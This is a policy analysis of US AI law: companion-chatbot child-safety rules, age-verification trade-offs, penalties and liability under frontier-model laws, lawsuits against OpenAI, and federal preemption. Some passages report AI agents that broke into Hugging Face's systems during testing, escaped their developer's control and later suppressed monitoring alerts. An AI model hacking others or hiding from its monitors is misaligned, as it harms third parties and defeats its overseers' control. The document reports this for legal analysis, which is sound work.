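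The notifications "Your French lesson is ready" and "Luna is waiting for you" both bring a child back to an app, and a language-learning company openly wants its users to form a daily habit. To enforce a ban on fostering dependence, a regulator would have to show what the message was meant to do, perhaps using internal documents or the company's experiments on which wording brought more children back. New York's list doesn't include notifications, though the Luna message could count as an emotional appeal. California requires both messages to be off until a parent turns them on. This blocks a useful reminder by default, but a parent can restore it in a minute, and no one has to argue about the message's purpose.

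### How age checks work and how often they fail

Operators can verify a user's age or estimate it. To verify it, they or a contractor check an identity document, often against a selfie, or look the user up in bank or mobile phone records. To estimate it, they use software that compares the user's face with patterns learned from photographs of people of known age. Some operators also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI's system for ChatGPT uses signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day its owner is active. Adults whom it mistakes for minors can verify their age.

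Software that estimates age from a person's face is too imprecise to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six programs and found that the best had an average error of about three years on visa photographs. The programs usually did worse on women's faces than on men's. In early results from an Australian government trial in 2025, estimates for school students were within 18 months of their true age only 85% of the time. Newer programs may do better, but their accuracy will still be limited because people of the same age look different.

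A stricter age check lets fewer minors pass as adults but wrongly rejects more adults. Suppose an app has 1 million users in New York, of whom 100,000 are minors. Suppose also that accepting anyone who looks at least 18 lets 10% of minors (10,000) pass and rejects 5% of adults (45,000), while accepting only people who look at least 25 lets 1% of minors (1,000) pass and rejects 25% of adults (225,000).

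| User must look at least | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors at first | Adults who then show identification | Adults left with the minors' version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10,000 | 45,000 | 36,000 | 9,000 |
| 25 | 1,000 | 225,000 | 180,000 | 45,000 |

The last two columns are based on the assumption that four in five of the adults who fail the check then prove their age with a document. Raising the limit from 18 to 25 keeps 9,000 more minors away from the adult version, but 144,000 more adults have to hand over identification and 36,000 more get a chatbot meant for children. Most of the minors wrongly passed as adults at 18 will be 16 or 17, so the higher limit does less for 12-year-olds than readers might infer from the totals.

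California relies first on a signal from the user's device. Under the state's Digital Age Assurance Act, the operating system asks for the user's age during account setup and passes an age bracket to apps. As enacted in 2025, the law doesn't require anyone to check the answer. This protects privacy and works well when a parent sets up the phone, but a 13-year-old who sets up her own can claim to be 30. New York doesn't let operators rely only on users' own statements that they are adults, so an operator there probably can't use the same signal to unlock the adult version. In either state, an operator can avoid the problem by giving everyone the protected version, at least until it knows that a user is an adult.

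### Congress and the other states

By July 2026, 12 states had passed some form of consumer chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse. Most of the companion laws are milder than New York's new one. Fox Rothschild describes a common pattern in which operators must have a way to respond to self-harm and must take reasonable measures against romantic bonds or excessive praise. In this pattern, the protections for minors apply only if the operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18.

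More laws will probably follow. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 state bills. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies have tried to shape the bills and want wording that would exempt some of their key products.

Congress has considered several competing bills, and none had become law by early December 2026.

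| Proposal | Main approach | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (Hawley) | Ban companions for minors | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, 30 April |
| CHATBOT Act (Cruz, Schatz and Curtis) | Parental controls, plus some bans on harmful replies | Senate Commerce Committee approved it, 5 August |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (Markey) | Limit manipulative design, advertising and use of minors' data | Senate Commerce Committee approved it, 5 August |
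| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no romantic interaction with children | Introduced in July |
| KIDS Act | Wider package on children's online safety | House passed it, 267 to 117, in June |

The GUARD Act is the strictest of them. According to Senator Hawley's office, it would also impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The committee vote was unanimous, but the senators may not have settled on a ban. The Miami Herald reported that Ted Cruz voted for the bill even though he had just introduced the CHATBOT Act.

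The CHATBOT Act would let parents decide whether their children can use chatbots and would let parents read the conversations, according to Legis1. In August the Senate Commerce Committee added provisions from another bill. These include regular disclosures and a ban on materially helping a minor to plan suicide, according to the Office of Senator Curtis. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) that the committee also weakened the Youth AI Privacy Act by removing its private right of action.

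The two chambers also disagree about a wider issue, whether to impose a duty of care, meaning a general obligation to prevent harm. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the House left out this duty, which senators consider essential. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified the competing Senate measure as the main obstacle to the House package. Like the frontier bills, these bills will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes them first.

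### Banning companions or banning features

A ban on companions is simpler to explain, and regulators don't have to judge individual replies. It suits an app built solely for romance. But its effect depends on how the law defines a companion. If the definition excludes general assistants, a teenager can still confide in one, and the ban doesn't change how it answers. A definition that includes them would take away a tool minors use for homework. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* notes that civil liberties and privacy groups consider the GUARD Act's language too broad.

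A ban on features also applies when a teenager uses a general assistant. It can still allow harmless or useful uses, such as practising a language with a cheerful chatbot. The drawback is constant argument about borderline replies.

New York's law nominally bans features, but few people would call a character a companion if it can't present itself as human, as having feelings or as a friend, and can't remember personal matters the next day. The law therefore differs little from the GUARD Act for romance apps, but a lot for assistants. Age errors matter more under a ban on companions, because an adult whom the software mistakes for a child loses the whole product rather than some of its features.

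The research supports bans on particular tactics, such as manipulative replies when a user says goodbye, better than it supports a ban on companions. The trials of companion chatbots studied only adults, so nobody yet knows whether a well-designed companion harms an ordinary teenager. James Steyer of Common Sense Media nonetheless said in the New York State Senate's announcement of the bill that research was "clear" that no one under 18 should use unsafe companions.

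### The First Amendment

In June 2025, the Supreme Court's 6–3 decision in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* made age checks easier to defend. The Texas law at issue required websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content was sexual material harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, that the power to keep it from them includes the power to check ages, and that the burden on adults was only incidental. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

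*Paxton* supports age checks for sexually explicit chatbots. It gives much less support to restrictions on chatbots that offer friendship, flattery or opinions, because minors have a right to receive most nonsexual speech. In 2011 the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to let the state create a new category of speech that is forbidden only for children. A company challenging New York's law would argue that its ban on "personal opinions" creates such a category.

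New York can answer that software has no opinions, so a chatbot misleads customers when it claims to have them or says it misses a child. This reply is strong for claims to be human but weak for flattery, because flattery can be true. The state could also argue that it is regulating design. The Ninth Circuit gave that argument some support in September 2025, when it let most of California's law on addictive social media feeds for minors stand but blocked a rule about displaying counts of likes. By the same reasoning, California's limits on chatbot time look safer than New York's list because they apply whatever the chatbot says.

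Judges are divided over how broadly *Paxton* applies. In December 2025 a federal judge in Texas blocked a law that would have made app stores verify every user's age and get parental consent for minors' downloads, and the state appealed. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's replies are speech. If New York loses in court over the broadest features, a clause in its law would let the other restrictions remain in force, including the bans on promoting self-harm and secrecy.

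### Privacy and teenagers who have nobody else

Age checks create records that thieves can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents from a contractor that helped handle age appeals. New York's duty to delete such records would reduce this risk if companies obey it, and using a separate checking company that never learns which app a person wants to use would reduce it further. Neither measure helps an adult who has no identity document and whom the face-checking software mistakes for a minor. If the law bans only certain features for minors, that adult can still use the minors' version, which is tolerable. A complete ban on companions for minors would leave the adult with no access, which is not tolerable.

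Parental access raises a different privacy problem. A parent who can read every conversation may learn that a child is in danger, but may also learn that a son is gay or that a daughter has described the parent's violence. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to a single federal mandate for all teenagers. Letting parents set limits and receive crisis alerts without reading transcripts would avoid much of the harm.

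Ambrose, whose think tank opposes blanket bans and mandatory age verification, recommends parental controls and narrow safeguards instead. That works for families with attentive parents, but under SB 1119, a 17-year-old whose parents won't link an account can't change the default limits. Some of the teenagers most likely to be in that position are also among those who most need someone to talk to.

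The laws don't forbid teenagers from asking chatbots for help. New York allows a direct response to a question about feelings, and California expressly lets chatbots give minors suitable information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But California also bars chatbots from attempting to diagnose or treat minors unless they are regulated medical devices, which will exclude some legitimate therapy apps as well as fraudulent ones. Its one-hour limit has no express exception for a crisis, so a girl who first mentions suicide after 58 minutes could be cut off two minutes later. The act allows operators to transfer her to a crisis line, but legislators should also let the session continue until she has reached someone.

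## Penalties, liability and the right to sue

Only a public authority can seek a fine from a company that breaks one of the frontier AI laws, but people injured by a companion chatbot can sue its operator under California's SB 243.

### The maximum penalties

| Law | Maximum | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier models** | | |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General |
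| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| **Companion chatbots** | | |
| California SB 243 | No cap; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Injured person |
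| New York AI companion law (Article 47) | $15,000 a day | Attorney General |
| New York law on unsafe features for minors (S9051B) | $25,000 for a violation | Attorney General |

The penalty under SB 53 depends on the violation's severity, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. A large frontier developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report a safety incident, or not following its own safety framework.

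Legislators lowered the maximum penalties in the California and New York laws. A California Legislature analysis shows that SB 53's maximum was once $10 million. New York's act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York courts can also order a developer to comply (Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). A large developer that operates in the state without filing its disclosure statement faces a separate penalty of $1,000 a day (Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*).

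None of the three state acts gives the victims of a catastrophe a right to sue. California's act lets employees sue over retaliation, but they can win only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

The European Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the AI Act's model rules, or that refuses to hand over documents or give access to a model. The Act gives injured people no claim for compensation, but they may have one under the EU's revised product liability directive, which treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

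A person can sue under SB 243 only if a violation caused them an "injury in fact". The court can award legal fees and order the operator to change its conduct. The person can still bring other claims, such as negligence.

### A maximum fine for the developer of Model A

Suppose that in 2028 the company with $2 billion in yearly revenue omits a required topic from its framework, skips a promised weapons test, tells the public that it ran the test, and reports a safety incident late. Suppose also that each state counts these as one first violation and three later ones.

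| Authority | Maximum at $2 billion in revenue | Maximum at $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California | $4 million | $4 million |
| New York | $10 million | $10 million |
| Illinois | $10 million | $10 million |
| All three states | $24 million (1.2% of revenue) | $24 million (0.05%) |
| European Commission | $60 million (3%) | $1.5 billion (3%) |

The three states together could take a little over four days of the smaller company's revenue, but only about four hours of the larger company's.

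A company that cares only about money will break a rule when its expected gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If skipping the test brings Model A to market six weeks early and earns the company an extra $100 million, the company would skip it even if it were certain to pay every maximum fine, a total of $84 million. With a one-in-two chance of paying, the expected cost falls to $42 million.

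Total penalties could rise if a court counted a continuing breach as a new violation each day. Ninety days without a compliant framework would then cost a developer up to $90 million in California alone. But SB 53's penalty clause sets no daily rate, and the developer would argue that one defective document is one violation.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have capped its largest penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones. These penalties would have applied to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Training Model A would cost about $135 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the caps would have been about $13.5 million and $40 million.

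### SB 243's damages across many users

Suppose a companion app knew in 2026 that 200,000 of its California users were minors, and never gave them the break reminders that SB 243 requires every three hours. At $1,000 per violation, one violation per user would total $200 million, and five per user would total $1 billion. By comparison, the winning bid for Character.AI was about $32 million.

The operator would probably pay far less, because each user must show an injury that resulted from the missing reminder. A teenager who would have ignored the reminder will struggle to show that its absence caused an injury. If only 1% of the users each won damages for one violation, the total would be $2 million. Many operators' terms also require users to go to private arbitration one at a time, although minors can often cancel contracts they have signed.

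Judges may also reduce a very large total. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a jury had found that a company made about 1.85 million unlawful automated calls, which came to $925 million at $500 a call. The Ninth Circuit told the trial court to reconsider whether an award that large was constitutional.

SB 243 is probably the stronger deterrent for a company of ordinary size, because any injured user can sue and total damages grow with the number of injured users. Penalties under the state frontier laws have low limits, and only one office in each state can seek them. For the largest developers, the EU's percentage-based fine is a more serious threat than SB 243.

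### Failing to report and causing harm

A developer can owe the state a penalty under SB 53 even if nobody was hurt. Liability for harm instead compensates the victim, who must prove an injury and that the defendant is legally responsible for it.

Suppose a frontier model helps a criminal make a pathogen that kills 60 people. If the developer followed its framework and reported the incident on time, it would owe nothing under SB 53. The families would have to sue under ordinary law, probably for negligence. If the developer reported a week late, it would owe the state up to $1 million, but the delay would help the families' case only if it contributed to the deaths.

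SB 53 stays on the reporting side of this line partly because of lobbying. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California traded away liability provisions. New York's unamended RAISE Act addressed harm that another person causes with a model. According to PYMNTS, it limited the developer's liability unless the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and a different design or better security could have prevented the harm. The families in the example would have a good case under that test if the developer had left out a filter that blocks requests about pathogens.

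### The SAFE AI Act's liability rule

Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face is clearly a third party, since it had not asked OpenAI's agents to do anything. A teenager who confides in a chatbot is its user, so the rule would probably not cover cases like *Raine*.

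The rule would make the most difference if it imposed strict liability, under which the victim does not have to prove carelessness. Hugging Face would then need to show only that OpenAI's models broke in and caused a loss. Under negligence law, it would also have to show what a careful developer would have done, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence about that.

The main legal arguments for and against strict liability for AI developers both concern foreseeability. A developer sued for negligence can argue that nobody could have predicted what its model did, and that defence may work best for the strangest and most dangerous behaviour. Opponents of strict liability answer that it is unfair to hold a company liable for harm it could not have prevented. Supporters can reply that the developer, unlike the victim, chose to run an unpredictable system. American courts already apply strict liability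 to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, even when the company takes every precaution.

Supporters also hope insurers would act as private inspectors, charging less to developers that isolate their tests properly. Insurers can do this for factories because they have records of thousands of fires, but they have few AI incidents to study. One faulty model could also injure many policyholders' customers at once. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 now requires reactor operators to carry private insurance and share the cost of larger accidents, in return for a cap on their liability. A similar cap for AI developers would make their risks easier to insure, but the public would bear any loss above it.

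Open-weight models are harder to fit into the rule. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, a stranger removes the safeguards, and the modified model attacks a hospital. The developer can't monitor the model or switch it off, and the stranger may have no money to pay damages. Making the developer pay may lead it to stop publishing weights, but otherwise the hospital may get no compensation. Congress could make the developer liable for the version it released. For modified versions, it could use a test like New York's, so that the developer would pay if the modification was foreseeable and preventable.

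Strict liability can also discourage useful releases. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, give the public another $10 billion in benefits and cause $2 billion in damage to third parties. Society would gain from the release, but a developer liable for all the damage would lose $1 billion by releasing the model, so it would keep the model to itself. With no liability, the developer would release the model even if it caused $12 billion in damage, which is more than the $11 billion total benefit.

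The rule is easiest to defend when a developer runs the agents itself, as in the Hugging Face break-in. The developer chooses the test, controls the network and can stop the agents. Making the developer pay for these break-ins also does not discourage anyone from publishing a model.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the break-in. He relied on older California laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the rules on public nuisance, which cover interference with rights that a community shares.

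Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. The complaint says OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

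OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. It said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court treated each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation, the penalty would start at $265,000. If it instead counted one violation for each Californian misled, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. The second method has some precedent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted hundreds of thousands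 of violations.

The nuisance claim is less certain. California courts have used public nuisance to make paint companies pay for removing lead from homes, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend the doctrine to opioid sales. OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed its test environment, so there is nothing left for a judge to stop. Bonta's best answer is his allegation that agents inside the company later suppressed monitoring alerts, which OpenAI reported in October.

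### The nonprofits' suit and other requests to stop development

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had asked the same San Francisco court for much more. They want it to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

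- recursive self-improvement;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The plaintiffs quote the companies' own leaders, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four.

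A private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which strengthens theirs. The order they want is a bigger obstacle. A judge would have to decide, without a statute on the subject, that a whole line of research is unlawful, and California courts can decline to settle complex economic policy under this law. The hacking allegations have a firmer legal basis, since unauthorised access to computers is already a crime.

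Florida sued OpenAI in June under consumer protection, negligence and product liability law, seeking up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)). In September the state asked the judge to bar new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The same article reports that the eight states suing OpenAI over ChatGPT want to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can align them with human values. After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models. The request may not have been the reason, because TNW had reported in August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

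Bot Mutiny notes a separate case alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow development.

### Enforcement of SB 53 and SB 243 so far

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the act by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this. It called the framework's wording ambiguous but said the safeguards were required only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. A penalty case would therefore have depended on how to interpret OpenAI's own wording.

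Bonta's use of the Unfair Competition Law makes sense because state officials had said the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The older law also allows restitution and recovery of profits, which are absent from SB 53's penalty clause.

SB 243 has not yet produced a reported judgment either. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the deaths in *Garcia* and *Raine*, so those families could not sue under it. Newer plaintiffs still rely heavily on ordinary law. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for instance, includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligence. For someone with a serious injury, these claims can be worth far more than SB 243's $1,000 per violation. That fixed sum matters most to users with small losses, who would otherwise have little reason to sue.

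## State laws and federal preemption

Congress could override any of these state laws with a single statute, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law displaces state laws that conflict with it. In express preemption, Congress specifies in the statute which state laws it displaces. Courts can also infer preemption, for example when a company can't obey both laws at once, or when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. By early December 2026 Congress had not expressly preempted the state laws on frontier models or companion chatbots, although some members had been trying to do so since spring 2025.

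A preemption clause can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident. If the law is a floor, New York can keep its stricter 72-hour deadline, just as states can set a minimum wage above the federal one. If it is a ceiling, the 15-day deadline applies in New York too.

### From the moratorium to the executive order

In 2025 House Republicans made the first serious attempt at preemption by adding a ten-year moratorium to a large budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Supporters cut the period to five years, but the Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Republicans tried again that November,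 according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order had the Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" under the order also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

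The order can't cancel a state statute, because an executive order only directs federal agencies. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, a treaty, an act of Congress, or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates one of these. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this argument within days of the signing. EPIC made it again in July 2026, when the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement that federal rules could implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts don't have to adopt that interpretation.

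The Justice Department's best-known cases have involved state AI laws other than frontier and companion laws. It joined xAI in challenging Colorado's 2024 act, which mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, but the state replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. In August the department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was then considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 or any companion law by early December.

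Federal officials can also influence states without suing. A frontier AI bill by Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator.

### What the preemption clauses would displace

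Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have written three versions of a preemption clause. The first was in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June 2026. The second was in the July version of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Trahan proposed the third in November, in a summary of a revised version of the bill.

| State rule | June draft | July FRONTIER Act | November revision |
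|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's frameworks and reports | Displaced for three years | Probably displaced | Kept where more protective |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Uncertain | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| SB 315's yearly audit | Displaced for three years | Probably displaced | Kept where more protective |
| SB 243 | Probably kept | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| New York's child-safety law (S9051B) | Probably kept, with room for dispute | Kept | Probably kept |

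The June clause would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. According to a summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would have spared general laws, common-law claims such as negligence, and laws on how people use or deploy AI. Trahan's office said that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. Beyond catastrophic risk, the clause would also have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content.

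In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed evaluators every six months to judge whether their safeguards were adequate, a much stronger check than the Illinois audit. But the draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, so New York and Illinois would have lost their faster deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft's definition of a frontier developer also excluded companies with revenue of $50 million or less. Federal law would not have required a transparency report from a start-up with $40 million in sales that trained Model A, and California could no longer have required one.

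The June clause had no separate exception for children. SB 243 would probably have survived because it regulates companies that offer chatbots to the public. New York's child-safety law does too, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that deployment is hard to separate from development when a law requires changes to how a company trains or designs a model. New York's law applies if a chatbot produces a forbidden reply at any point, so OpenAI might argue that it could comply only by retraining its model. New York could answer that its law regulates the product offered to minors, and that filters and instructions might be enough to comply.

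The sponsors narrowed the clause over seven weeks, according to Capitol Releases. Under the July bill, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, states could not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations related to it, and incident reporting. The clause covers fewer subjects than the June version, but it has no end date.

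The word "new" is ambiguous. If it refers to duties that states create after the bill becomes law, SB 53 and the Illinois audit would survive. If it means duties beyond those in the federal bill, states could keep only the rules that match the federal ones. The ban on enforcing such laws suggests the sponsors wanted to displace existing ones, and the July summary from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. Judges don't have to follow a summary, so naming the three laws in the bill would be safer.

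Illinois would lose less than this suggests, because the July bill contains a yearly compliance audit much like the one in SB 315. California would probably keep its whistleblower protections, which fall outside the three areas. Those protections would still be needed, because the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

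The July clause might also leave states with their strongest powers. California's AB 1 would let Cal OES suspend a model, and SB 27 would let the agency limit the computing power used for research. Neither power is a requirement for disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The bill makes its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but this limit does not mention state officials. California might therefore lose the power to demand a safety framework but keep the power to shut down a model. A court could still decide that a state shutdown order obstructs the federal scheme.

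New York's child-safety law is much less likely to be preempted under this version of the bill, which expressly lets states protect minors, including through age verification, parental controls and rules on content that promotes self-harm. That exception covers only part of California's SB 243, because the act also protects adults. SB 243's crisis protocol should still survive, because it does not concern catastrophic risk. Its requirement for a yearly report on crisis referrals is slightly less certain to survive, because the preempted area of incident reporting includes "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and the bill treats a company that both builds and offers a chatbot as a developer. California would argue that it is regulating deployment, which the bill allows.

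Families could still sue for negligence under either version. California could also continue its case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. That case relies on general consumer protection and nuisance law.

Trahan's November revision would make the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum, preempting weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act also would not override stronger state laws.

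A federal floor leaves courts to decide which law is more protective. For example, the July bill makes theft of model weights a reportable incident even if nobody is injured, while New York's law makes it reportable only if someone is injured but requires the report within 72 hours. If the federal deadline were 15 days, a judge comparing the two laws as a whole would have to choose between broader coverage and faster reports. Comparing them one provision at a time would avoid this choice, and a developer could obey both laws.

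### Why child safety is usually exempt

Even the December 2025 order, which directed officials to draft a national law for Congress, told them not to propose preempting state child-safety protections. Part of the reason is political. During the 2025 fight over the moratorium, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated an exemption for laws on children's online safety. She then withdrew her support because she thought the wording could still let large technology companies exploit children, and the Senate voted the moratorium down soon afterwards.

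There are also good legal and practical reasons to let states regulate companion chatbots. States have long had the main responsibility for protecting children, and the national security arguments for federal control hardly apply to these chatbots. An operator can also give teenagers in New York a different version of a chatbot by changing its instructions and filters, without training a separate model for each state.

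But the exemption is hard to reconcile with the argument about compliance costs, because state laws on children's chatbots differ from one another more than the frontier laws do. New York and California, for example, have different rules on what a chatbot may remember about a minor. If Congress cared only about making compliance cheaper, it would preempt the chatbot laws first.

### Arguments for one national rule

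Supporters of preemption argue that conflicting state rules cost money and deter investment. H.R. 5388, a House bill reproduced on congress.wiki, states in its findings that small businesses bear a disproportionate share of the cost. That concern is reasonable for companion chatbot laws, since a start-up with a few employees may have users in every state, but it is a poor argument against the frontier model laws, whose heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

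A more general argument is that frontier models are national products. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules affect people in Ohio, who can't vote for the legislators who made them. The task force could argue in court that such laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. That argument would be hard to win after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. Congress has much more freedom than the courts to decide that a subject needs one national rule.

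The national security argument is strongest for testing, because federal agencies have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that state emergency offices lack. But the three state laws mostly require documents and leave the testing to developers. Sending incident reports to several state offices does create more places where they could be stolen. The July FRONTIER Act would only partly solve this, because state attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports.

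The sponsors of the June draft also argued that protections should not "exist only in a handful of states", according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). This is a good reason for a federal law, but a federal minimum that states could exceed would protect people in the other states just as well as a law that barred stricter state rules.

### Arguments for leaving the states free

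Defenders of state laws point out that Congress has been much slower than the states. Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills passed committees in Congress in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. That month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

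A ceiling would make slow federal action more dangerous, because states could not respond to a new kind of harm and the public would have to wait for Congress to amend its law. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" for this reason. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for a strong federal floor that would let states go further.

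States can also try different rules and copy the ones that work. Illinois is about to test whether outside audits are practical, after legislators in California and New York dropped them. If the audits fail, Illinois can repeal them more easily than Congress could repeal a national requirement. But states can't easily compare how well their frontier laws prevent catastrophes, because the same few companies operate in all three states and catastrophes are rare. Companion laws are easier to evaluate, because researchers could compare teenagers in New York with similar teenagers in a state that has no such law.

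### Whether the frontier laws are a patchwork

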